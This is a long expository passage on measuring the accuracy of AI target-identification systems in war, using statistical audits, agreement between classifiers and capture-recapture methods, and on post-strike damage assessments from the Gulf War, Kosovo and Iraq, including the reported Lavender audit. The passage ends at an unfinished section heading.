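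Wrong labels can make a program's score too low or too high. Suppose a program is right 96% of the time about whether an image shows a launcher, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong (both numbers are invented). If the program and the labels are never wrong on the same image, they disagree on 9% of images, and the program scores 91%. If every image the program gets wrong is also mislabelled, they disagree on only 1%, and the program scores 99%. A program that repeats its labellers' mistakes can therefore outscore a more accurate one.

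Comparing scores from different tests is just as risky. The Missouri team trained one network on sites worldwide and another only on Chinese sites, with less than a twentieth as many examples. The China-only network scored 98.2% and the worldwide network 96.4%, which the researchers took as strong evidence that a network trained on one country works better there. They may be right, but each network had its own test set, and the Chinese sites resembled each other more, so an easier test may explain part of the difference. Running both networks on the same Chinese images would have settled the question.

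### What a confidence score is worth

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the reports it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The table shows an invented test of 300 reports.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 90% | 100 | 65 | 65% |

This system is well calibrated at 50% and overconfident above that. Its higher scores still carry some information, because reports with 90% confidence are right more often than those with 70%. Engineers can correct the scale by displaying 65% wherever the model produces 90%.

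The correction holds only while conditions stay the same. If half the vehicles in that test were launchers but only one in a hundred is in the field, only about 2% of field reports with 90% confidence would be correct, because precision falls when launchers are rarer. An officer who saw "90%", or even the corrected "65%", would be badly misled.

Confidence scores were similarly misleading in the Chinese search, where every candidate was based on detections above 99% confidence but fewer than one in a hundred was real. This did no harm because the researchers used the scores only to choose what people should look at. Using them to approve strikes would have been disastrous. Accepting the Air Force program's reports at 90% confidence would have let through about three wrong identifications for each right one.

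A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If 1% of vehicles are launchers, a program that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Testers therefore need to report calibration together with precision and recall.

### How many error-free trials are enough?

Suppose a system makes no errors in *n* trials. Its true error rate *p* may still be above zero. If trials are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p* the chance is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly

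*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred error-free trials therefore support a claim of at most one error in 100, and about 3,000 support a claim of at most one in 1,000. A single error in those 3,000 trials raises the bound to about one in 630. The testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to get back to one in 1,000. If the developers instead correct the model, the count starts again because the model has changed. They also need new cases, because a model adjusted to pass the old cases may do unusually well on those cases.

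The trials have to be representative and independent, and military data are often neither. Three thousand frames from 100 drone flights may amount to only 100 trials if the 30 frames from each flight tend to be right or wrong together. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3%, not 0.1%. Trials also have to be counted separately for each condition. If 100 of 3,000 independent trials took place in snow, an error-free test supports a claim that the error rate in snow is at most 3%. If only 30 trials included a launcher, the system could still miss 10% of launchers even after an error-free test.

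Rare but terrible errors are the hardest to rule out. Suppose a system wrongly flags none of 300 hospitals in a test. Its true error rate could still be 1%, which would mean ten wrongly flagged hospitals in a country with 1,000.

Testing life-critical software directly would take impossibly long. In 1993, Butler and Finelli found that using models to extrapolate from the fall in failures as developers fix faults also takes too much testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published by Littlewood and Strigini the same year, shows how little can be predicted from an error-free record alone. If someone starts with no particular view of a system's failure rate and then sees it run without failure for a given time, there is only about an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. Expecting much more requires strong evidence from elsewhere, such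 as a very simple design or a mathematical proof, neither of which a neural network offers.

Target detection is still far from these limits. A few dozen trials are enough to expose a system that is wrong on 40% of objects. But even a far better system could make many mistakes in a large war. The US campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If an AI chose every target and nobody checked its choices, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 13 wrong strikes. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, testers would need about 13,000 error-free trials for even odds that a campaign of that size would have no wrong strikes. Tests can't realistically provide much more assurance than that, so each target still needs separate checks, however well the system scores.

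### Testing capacity at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense has made such tests harder to run. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that major systems undergo before service. Kane and Chaudhry write in an August 2026 opinion article that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the director's office staff by about half in May 2025 and gave the office seven days to do it. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The department's Responsible AI Office took on some of the work for AI, but began losing staff soon after it started writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026.

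Meanwhile the department has sped up adoption. Its AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. The strategy also required the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month deadline. It named assurance, work to establish that systems are reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee for AI, and the department missed the deadlines for all three.

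Under the 3/*n* rule, testers need at least 3,000 error-free trials to support a claim of one error in 1,000, or 100 a day with a 30-day deadline. A computer can easily run that many on a labelled image set. If an expert has to spend half an hour checking each written answer against its sources, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours, or about nine people working full-time for the month. That is feasible for one model and one task, but much harder with eight approved suppliers, many tasks and new versions every few months.

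The department has serious reasons to hurry. Project Maven began out of concern about a possible war with China, and Kraus thinks keeping up with competitors may be the strongest argument for automating war. Manson told Bateman that some service members are furious at having to use technology far less sophisticated than their phones. A long approval process can also leave troops with an obsolete model. Kane and Chaudhry themselves think many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner, and say approval to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months.

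Delay may also lead to civilian deaths. One Maven team member claimed that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the project had put AI on drone cameras sooner. Person-detection software might have detected the child in the video, but it would have done little to correct the central mistake about the water containers. A test on recordings of past strikes, with the outcomes hidden from the software, would be better evidence than either guess.

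The case for speed is stronger for some uses than others. People have told Manson that commanders would accept more identification errors at sea, in an area that civilian ships had been told to leave, than in a city. A department could reasonably demand less testing for use in such an area. Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up the cybersecurity approval of new models while keeping a separate test of whether the models do what their makers claim. They want independent centres to compare each new version with human analysts on classified data, try to trick it into errors, and measure how carefully operators check its outputs at wartime speed. This would preserve most of the speed, because testers could reuse the same cases if they kept those cases secret from the developers.

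AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, need different tests. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents undermine eight assumptions behind them. For example, testers assume they can specify a system's inputs, but an agent picks its own sources. They also assume the system in service is the one they tested, but an agent that remembers earlier work keeps changing even if nobody updates it.

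Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. Narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Testers would limit the agent to a defined mission, enforce some limits in software, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and score every step as well as the final answer. In an invented example, they might ask an agent 50 times to list the airfields in a region from three named databases, and check each search against a known answer. A run would fail if the list was right only because two mistakes cancelled out.

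The proposals would also give test results expiry conditions and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. In the airfield example, the approval might lapse after 60 days or whenever the model or a database changed. The proposals don't cover how well people can supervise an agent. Measuring that would take experiments with operators, who can't learn how far to trust an agent until testers have established how reliably it performs.

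## How can accuracy be estimated when the truth is mostly unknown?

A random audit avoids one weakness of a test set because its cases come from the system's actual work. Auditors take a random sample of outputs, find out the truth about each one, and use the share that are correct to estimate accuracy across all the outputs. The sample has to be random because checking only the outputs that are easy to verify would show how accurate the system is on those cases alone.

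### The reported audit of Lavender

An audit of this kind reportedly preceded the mass use of Lavender, an Israeli program that flags suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six anonymous intelligence officers. They said the program analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected. They judged about 90% of the selections correct, and the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the raw intelligence.

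At its peak, the program flagged about 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man. Reviewing the whole list at that speed would take about 206 staff-hours, compared with 18,500 at half an hour per person.

The officers did not give the exact sample size. If it was 300, and the auditors judged 270 correct, the standard error of the 90% figure is

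√(0.9 × 0.1/300) ≈ 0.017.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 87% to 93%. For 37,000 people, a 10% error rate means 3,700 wrongly flagged, with a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. A sample of 300 cases is enough for a rough estimate even for a list this long, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the list.

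But the estimate applies only to the list the auditors sampled. One officer said that on days with too few targets, the army lowered the score at which it would attack someone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original cut-off flagged 20,000 people, 90% of them correctly, and a lower one added 17,000 people, of whom only 60% were militants. The list would then contain 8,800 errors, not the 3,700 that the 90% estimate would predict, and its precision would be 76%. The auditors could detect this only by drawing a new sample that included the added names.

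The audit also couldn't identify which people the program had wrongly flagged. One source said that mistakes "were treated statistically". The short reviews did little to identify these people, because a civilian man passes a check that covers only the target's sex.

### What the audit counted as true

The 90% figure refers to affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left, counts as an operative. Another, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. If the auditors used the same loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct identifications, and the true share of militants would be below 90%.

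The account also doesn't explain how the auditors established the truth. They presumably consulted other intelligence files, which may have contained some of the same phone records the program used. If they caught only half of the wrong identifications, the sample would have contained 60 errors instead of the 30 they found. Accuracy would then be 80%, and about 7,400 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly flagged.

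A larger sample narrows the interval but does not correct errors in the auditors' judgements. Newer audit methods have the same limitation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which proposes auditing AI with human judgements and help from language models, lists noise in the human labels and shifts in the data among the things it does not fully model.

In a reply published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI,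 notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

If the military's reply is right, the 90% figure describes what the analysts start with, and the error rate among the targets they approve could be lower. A random audit of approved targets would show how many errors the analysts removed.

### Adding a model's judgements to a small audit

Verified cases are expensive, so statisticians look for ways to learn more from each one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small verified sample with a model's predictions for a much larger set of cases. To estimate an average, they calculate

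average prediction over the large set − average of (prediction − truth) over the verified cases.

The second term corrects for the model's bias.

In a hypothetical example, a detector has produced 10,000 reports, and a reviewing model marks 78% of them as correct. Analysts establish the truth about another 200 reports, drawn at random from the same stream. The model marked 160 of these 200 (80%) as correct, but only 150 (75%) were, because it passed 15 false reports and rejected five true ones. The model therefore overstated the detector's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, by five percentage points in this sample. Subtracting those five points from 78% gives an estimated precision of 73%.

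The 200 verified cases alone would give an estimate of 75%. The combined estimate is lower because the model passed a slightly larger share of reports in the sample than in the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many good reports.

The margin of error also shrinks. For the verified cases alone it is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or 6.0 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for combining them with yes-or-no predictions, and here it comes to

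1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/10,000 + (0.10 − 0.05²)/200) ≈ 4.4 points,

where 0.10 is the share of verified cases that the model misjudged. Without the model, analysts would have to verify about 370 cases to get the same margin. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such estimates, calls this number the effective sample size.

A poor reviewing model makes the estimate less certain. If it misjudged 30% of the cases with the same net bias, the margin would be 7.6 points, wider than with no model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) adds a weight that adapts to the quality of the predictions and can shrink towards zero when they are useless.

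*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that bad predictions can make an estimate much less accurate. In a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, with 100 verified cases, the plain method's average squared error was about 350 times that of using the verified cases alone. Rescaling the AI evaluator's scores to fit the human judgements fixed this, but the error was then only about 2% lower than without the evaluator.

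The basic method makes no assumption about the model's quality, but it requires the verified cases to be a random sample of the same population. Sites that troops happened to capture or that a commander chose to strike don't meet this condition. The model also must not have trained on the verified cases.

Survey statisticians have long used the same kind of correction, and a related method works for satellite imagery. *DISCount* (2023) estimates the number of damaged buildings in a region by having people count them in a few image tiles. The more damaged buildings a detector reports in a tile, the more likely that tile is to be sampled. If the detector reports 5,000 in all, and people find an average of 0.8 damaged buildings for each one reported in the sampled tiles, the estimate is 4,000. Tiles where the detector reports nothing still need some chance of selection, or the estimate will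 leave out any damaged buildings the detector missed there.

### What agreement can reveal

Sometimes there are no verified cases at all. Agreement between classifiers can then reveal their accuracy, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose each classifier answers yes or no, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true. Let *p*ᵢ be the accuracy of classifier *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ the share of cases on which classifiers *i* and *j* agree. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

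*a*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ),

which rearranges to

(2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1) = 2*a*ᵢⱼ − 1.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show that three classifiers are enough to estimate accuracy without labels if their errors are independent, because there are three unknown accuracies and three agreement rates. Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, where *p*₁ is the first classifier's accuracy, so *p*₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for the second classifier and 0.7 for the third. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the user must also assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

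Now suppose that the first two classifiers share a source and are both wrong on 5% of cases, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. They are still 90% and 80% accurate, but they now agree on 80% of cases. The formula overestimates their accuracy, at about 95% and 84%, and underestimates the third classifier's, at about 68%.

Unequal error rates also distort the result. Suppose half of all buildings are military, and each of three classifiers misses 40% of those but wrongly flags only 2% of the rest. Each classifier's accuracy is 79%. Even if their errors are independent within each class, the formula gives 85%, because all three fail mostly on the military buildings. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises the three-classifier solution partly because an overall error rate mixes the two classes' error rates with the base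 rate.

Platanios and colleagues accept that real errors are seldom independent. With *N* classifiers there are 2^*N* − 1 unknown error rates, one for each set of classifiers that might fail together, but only 2^*N* − *N* − 1 agreement rates. Three classifiers therefore give four equations with seven unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. The researchers choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth. This is good evidence that the method works on those data, but it would overstate the accuracy of several checks that all rely on one stale database.

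### Counting the unknowns

Statisticians had studied the problem much earlier, mostly for medicine. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their method gives each observer a separate error rate for each class, so the rates don't have to be equal.

The analyst first guesses the true label of each case, for example by taking the majority answer. The analyst then treats these guesses as true and calculates how often each observer gives each answer for each class. The analyst uses those rates to calculate a new probability for every label, which gives reliable observers more influence. These last two steps repeat until the results settle.

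The second step assumes that if a building is a barracks, the chance that one observer answers "barracks" and another "school" is the product of their separate chances. This is correct only if their errors are independent within each class. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers that labelled comments in computer code, and used 400 human labels to anchor it. Two classifiers and one set of cases are not enough to estimate accuracy without some outside information.

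Hui and Walter worked out in 1980 how much information is enough to estimate accuracy when the truth is unknown, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains how to count the unknowns and the observable quantities. For yes-or-no tests, the unknowns are the base rate in each population and two error rates for each test. The observable quantities are the shares of cases with each pattern of answers. Three tests produce eight patterns, but the shares must add up to one, so only seven can vary freely. In the table, areas take the place of populations.

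| Design | Unknowns | Observable shares | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, one area | 3 | 1 | No |
| Two checks, one area | 5 | 3 | No |
| Two checks, two areas | 6 | 6 | Yes, if errors are independent |
| Three checks, one area | 7 | 7 | Yes, if errors are independent |
| Two checks, two areas, shared errors allowed | 8 | 6 | No |
| Three checks, one area, any dependence allowed | 15 | 7 | No |

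In general, *R* independent tests need at least *R*/(2^(*R* − 1) − 1) populations, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* states that the two-population design assumes the base rates differ, each test works equally well in both populations, and the tests' errors are independent. An army might compare a border region full of launchers with a quiet province. But the assumption of equal performance is doubtful, because a detector can do much worse on new terrain, as Maven reportedly did in the Philippines. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can also perform very poorly if the base rates are similar.

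Dependence is common in medicine too, such as when two tests measure the same substance in the blood. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring dependence can bias the estimates, and that analysts need to know which tests are dependent before they can correct for it. Correcting for dependence between two checks adds two unknowns, one for shared misses and one for shared false alarms.

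Having as many observable shares as unknowns isn't always enough to solve for the unknowns. Two dependent checks used in three areas have nine of each, but the problem is unsolvable. The results in every area are a mixture of two patterns, one from military sites and one from civilian sites. Without limits on how the checks' errors can depend on each other, these mixtures don't determine the two patterns, and adding areas only adds more mixtures.

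Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if the errors of a panel of language models can depend on each other in any way, the models' answers are compatible with every base rate from 0% to 100%. The proof uses a case in which the models give each pattern of answers equally often whether the truth is yes or no. The answers then carry no information about the truth, and no one can rule this case out from the answers alone.

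One solution is to measure accuracy on verified cases elsewhere. Suppose such cases show that a classifier flags at least 80% of military buildings and clears at least 90% of civilian ones. If it flags 30% of the buildings in a new area, the military share there is at most 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, and at least (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 22%. These limits hold only if the classifier performs at least as well in the new area.

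The same approach works for a panel of models, even when their errors are dependent, and recording which model gave which answer helps. When Chen and colleagues used three models to label toxic text, calibrating each model separately gave a range of possible base rates about half as wide as counting votes did.

### Newer work on agreement

Agreement with the majority answer can be an excellent guide to accuracy when the majority is usually correct. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on eye charts where the reader has to say which way each symbol points. A model's agreement with the majority had a correlation of 0.998 with its true accuracy. One model agreed with the majority on 67.7% of symbols and was correct on 64.1%. But the models tended to answer "right" when unsure, so on a chart where every symbol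 pointed right, they could agree and be correct without reading the symbols.

An average can also hide cases where models agree on a wrong answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that models from two leading families sometimes gave the same wrong answer to every variation of a financial question. No method that relies on agreement alone could detect this error.

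Other researchers try to model the dependence between AI judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adapts a physics model of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. The adapted model has a term for each pair of judges that represents their tendency to give the same answer, so that their agreement counts for less. The correction can be large, since the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was only about as informative as two independent judges. This approach is more realistic than assuming independence, but researchers still have to choose which kinds of dependence to allow, and the judges' answers alone can't fully determine that choice.

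### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same arithmetic, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many sites two searches have missed.

Suppose one method finds 80 real sites, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first method found 48 of the 60 sites on the second list, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all sites, the total is 80/0.8, or 100. In general,

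estimated total = (first list × second list)/sites on both lists.

The two lists contain 92 different sites, so about eight remain unfound. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about eight either way.

If there were also 50 sites in tunnels that neither method can see, the lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150. The searchers would think they had found 92% of the sites when they had found only 61%.

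The estimate can also be too high. Suppose there are 50 sites in desert and 50 in forest. One method finds 40 of the desert sites and 10 of the forest sites, and the other does the reverse. If the methods find sites independently within each landscape, they share eight sites in each, or 16 in all. The formula then gives 50 × 50/16, or about 156 sites. Applying it to each landscape separately gives the correct count of 50 in each.

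Errors in the lists can also inflate the estimate. If each method in the first example reported ten additional false sites, none of them shared, the estimate would rise from 100 to 131. Recording the same real site under different coordinates in the two lists has a similar effect, because the site is then not counted in the overlap. Analysts therefore have to verify and match the entries before using the formula.

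*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the overlap between two methods can set an upper limit on recall, but never a useful lower limit. The upper limit holds if the sites that one method finds are at least as easy as average for the other to find, because the true number of misses is then at least as large as the formula suggests. Overlap can't set a useful lower limit because there may always be more sites that no method can detect.

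In a hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 scientific papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Nobody has judged the other 800, so recall could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another six. If a paper found by one is more likely to be found by the other, all three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30/6, or 150, acceptable papers, and recall is at most 44%. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 more. The same limits apply to software that screens images for missile sites and passes only some of them to analysts.

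### Which assumptions the outputs can test

Outputs alone can expose some false assumptions. With four classifiers, an analyst can form four groups of three and estimate each classifier's accuracy from every group that includes it. If the errors are independent, the estimates for each classifier should match. In the earlier example, a fourth classifier with independent errors would reveal the problem, because the first classifier's estimated accuracy would be about 0.95 in a group with the second but 0.90 in the group without it. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) reports experiments in which the estimates matched when correlations were small and conflicted when they were large.

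Accuracy estimates from different groups of classifiers can match even when the classifiers share errors, so a match is weaker evidence about independence than a conflict. Suppose four classifiers are each 80% accurate, and every pair is wrong together on 10% of cases instead of the 4% that independence predicts. Every pair then agrees on 80% of cases, and every group of three gives an estimated accuracy of 89%. The estimates match because the shared fault affects all four classifiers equally, as a stale database entry might.

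Disagreement between reviewers can prove that at least one of them falls short of a required standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm that gives no false positives. If two reviewers disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they must have made at least 30 errors between them, so they cannot both be at least 90% accurate. The alarm does not go off if they make the same mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses similar reasoning to show that GPT-4 could have been right on no more than about 25% of the comparisons that human experts called ties. It notes that such logic can set only upper limits on accuracy.

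Measuring the correlation between errors also requires labels. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) notes that models' scores on different tests can rise and fall together just because some models are better overall. To find out whether the tests share a fault, researchers have to know which models are actually acceptable and measure the correlation among those that are not.

| Assumption | What outputs alone can show | What verified cases can show |
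|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | Some violations | How often the checks fail together |
| Classifiers do better than chance | Nothing, from agreement rates | Accuracy on each class |
| A check works equally well in two areas | Some conflicts, if there are more checks than the minimum | Accuracy in each area |
| Auditors' labels are right | Disagreements between auditors | The auditors' error rate, if stronger ground truth is available |
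| At least one method can see every site | Nothing | Sites that all the methods missed |

Testing the assumption about hidden sites requires a random sample of places that no method flagged. Chang and Zhang show that the sample needed for a given margin of error doesn't grow with the number of AI agents. In their example, checking 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated is enough to estimate the missed share of all 1,000 papers to within five percentage points.

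Rare targets need far larger samples. The invented detector from earlier left 9,415 vehicles unflagged, ten of them launchers. A random sample of 500 would contain half a launcher on average. If it contained none, under the 3/*n* rule there could still be up to 56 missed launchers, so the detector might have found anywhere from 62% to 100% of all launchers. Whoever verifies the sample must also be able to recognise what the detector missed. For the 50 sites in tunnels, that would take somebody on the ground or a sensor that can detect tunnels.

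## What can be learned after a strike?

After a strike, armed forces usually look at the target again, which gives them a chance to check the AI output or database entry that led to the strike. Battle damage assessment, the estimate of what was hit and with what effect, is mainly meant to help commanders decide whether to strike again. An assessor needs to know whether a building can still be used, but not necessarily whether it was actually a barracks.

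### A hit and a correct target

The US assessed strikes in the 1991 Gulf War in three phases, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Phase I reports used the first images to state whether a mission had hit or missed. Phase II reports, also based on imagery, described the physical damage in more detail and estimated its effect on the target's function. Phase III reports took longer because analysts also used intercepted signals, human sources and tactical reconnaissance to judge whether the target could still function.

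All three phases start from the target list. A photograph of a collapsed roof can confirm that a bomb hit the planned point, but not that the list described the building correctly. A phase I report on the school in Minab could have recorded a successful hit. In 1991, US intelligence misidentified the function of five aimpoints for Tomahawk cruise missiles, and even perfect hits would not have revealed the mistakes.

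Decoys exploit the same gap. The Independent reported that during the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian forces protected a bridge by building a fake one from polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away, and that NATO "destroyed" the fake many times.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's phase III reports also covered only 432 fixed targets, although US Central Command had identified 772 by the end of the war. Central Command chose which targets to assess, and GAO warned that they did not necessarily represent the rest. Some images may have predated the strike because the mission was delayed. After the war, nobody tried to verify the vast majority of the reports.

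### The Gulf War

The Pentagon told Congress that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets with 80% of its bombs. GAO checked this against a database that the aircraft's own wing compiled, mainly from cockpit video. Of 1,677 reported hits, 535 (32%) lacked supporting video or conflicted with other data. One reported hit had the remark "Hit on wrong bunker" beside it. For 96 reported hits there was no video, so the wing relied on the pilot's account. For 69 others the video was faulty or did not show the impact.

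The wing had also relaxed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, a bomb without video counted as a miss, and landing more than three feet from the aimpoint was a "gross error". During the war, a bomb counted as a hit if officers thought it had probably harmed the enemy, even if it struck the bunker next to the intended one.

GAO put the true hit rate between 55% and 80%. The lower figure excludes every doubtful hit, which is probably too strict because some near misses would have caused the intended damage. A quarter of the scheduled strikes dropped no bombs, mostly because of bad weather, so a scheduled strike had only a 41% to 60% chance of hitting its target.

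An Army team on the ground examined 163 tanks that Iraqi forces had left behind. The Iraqis had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which the team attributed only 28, or 19%, to weapons fired or dropped from aircraft. The team examined whichever tanks it could find, so this was not a random sample.

The CIA used aerial photographs of 12 Iraqi divisions to estimate that aircraft had destroyed 1,135 of their 2,665 tanks before the ground war. Its method counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed by aircraft, so it could not distinguish bombed tanks from any that had broken down or lost their crews. Inspectors can often tell the difference by examining the tank.

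Inspection also revealed sites missing from the target list. Wartime assessments counted 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites as destroyed. United Nations inspectors later visited more than 60 locations in connection with chemical weapons alone. Most showed no sign of having held such weapons during the war, but Khamisiyah did, and it was not among the 21. Damage assessments can't reveal such omissions because they cover only sites that were targeted.

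### The tanks of Kosovo

When NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo ended in June 1999, the Pentagon reported about 120 successful attacks on tanks and self-propelled guns. A Serbian general admitted to losing only 13 tanks. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, ordered a review, and investigators visited 429 sites. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) reported the review's findings on 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

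| Finding | Claimed strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on site | 26 |
| No wreck, but other evidence supported the claim | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another strike | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

NATO counted the first two groups, which gave 93 successful strikes. The fair comparison is with the 26 wrecks, which were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000). Many people instead compared the 93 with the 14 tanks alone, a figure Newsweek published in May 2000 from a leaked draft of the ground survey.

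The dispute is about the 67 claims with no wreck. For these, NATO required at least one source besides the aircrew's report, such as cockpit video, a forward air controller's account or images from before and after the strike. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), by a consultant who had worked on the analysis for the Air Force, defends the count. It argues that the survey team started too late, in early July, after the Serbs had taken damaged vehicles home on about a hundred heavy transporters. All 26 vehicles left behind were beyond repair, which fits this explanation.

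*Disjointed War*, a study by the research institute RAND, is more sceptical. It argues that Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters and little reason to risk air attack to recover scrap, and it reports that the survey team found no drag marks. According to Castle, however, NATO's evidence did include such marks. The RAND study also cites Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations, which list 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 afterwards. NATO found more than nine wrecked tanks, so the declarations can't be a full record of losses unless Yugoslavia replaced some tanks.

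Part of the gap may exist because NATO's 93 included damaged vehicles, some of which crews could have repaired. The 26 wrecks are good evidence of a minimum number destroyed. The other 67 are less certain because the second source was not always evidence for the same claim. Cockpit video can show an explosion without showing that the target was a real tank, and the Serbs built decoys out of logs and old lorry wheels to look like tanks from the air. The table's nine decoys are only the ones NATO recognised, and any it missed may be among the 67.

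### Civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq

Assessments from the air can miss dead civilians even more easily than they miscount tanks. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied US military records from Afghanistan, looked at 21 cases in which later inquiries confirmed civilian casualties. The first assessments from aircraft had missed them in 19. Overhead video doesn't show bodies under a roof, and viewers often can't tell a dead farmer from a dead fighter. Because Lewis's sample included only cases where an inquiry had found harm, it doesn't show how often first assessments are wrong in general.

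The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal looked for cases that the military had not found. For *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times Magazine in 2017, they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and officials, and compared their findings with satellite images and military data. About one in five of the US-led coalition's strikes in their sample had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of about one in 157 that the coalition acknowledged. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby.

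They worked in areas that Islamic State had held, so the rate may have been lower across the whole campaign. This could explain part of the 31-fold difference, but hardly all of it. One case shows how the military's records could be so wrong. The coalition had published a video of a strike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. The target was the home of Basim Razzo, and the strike killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The video accurately showed that the bombs had hit the intended buildings, but the description of the target came from the same intelligence as the strike and was wrong.

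### The vehicle at Barisha

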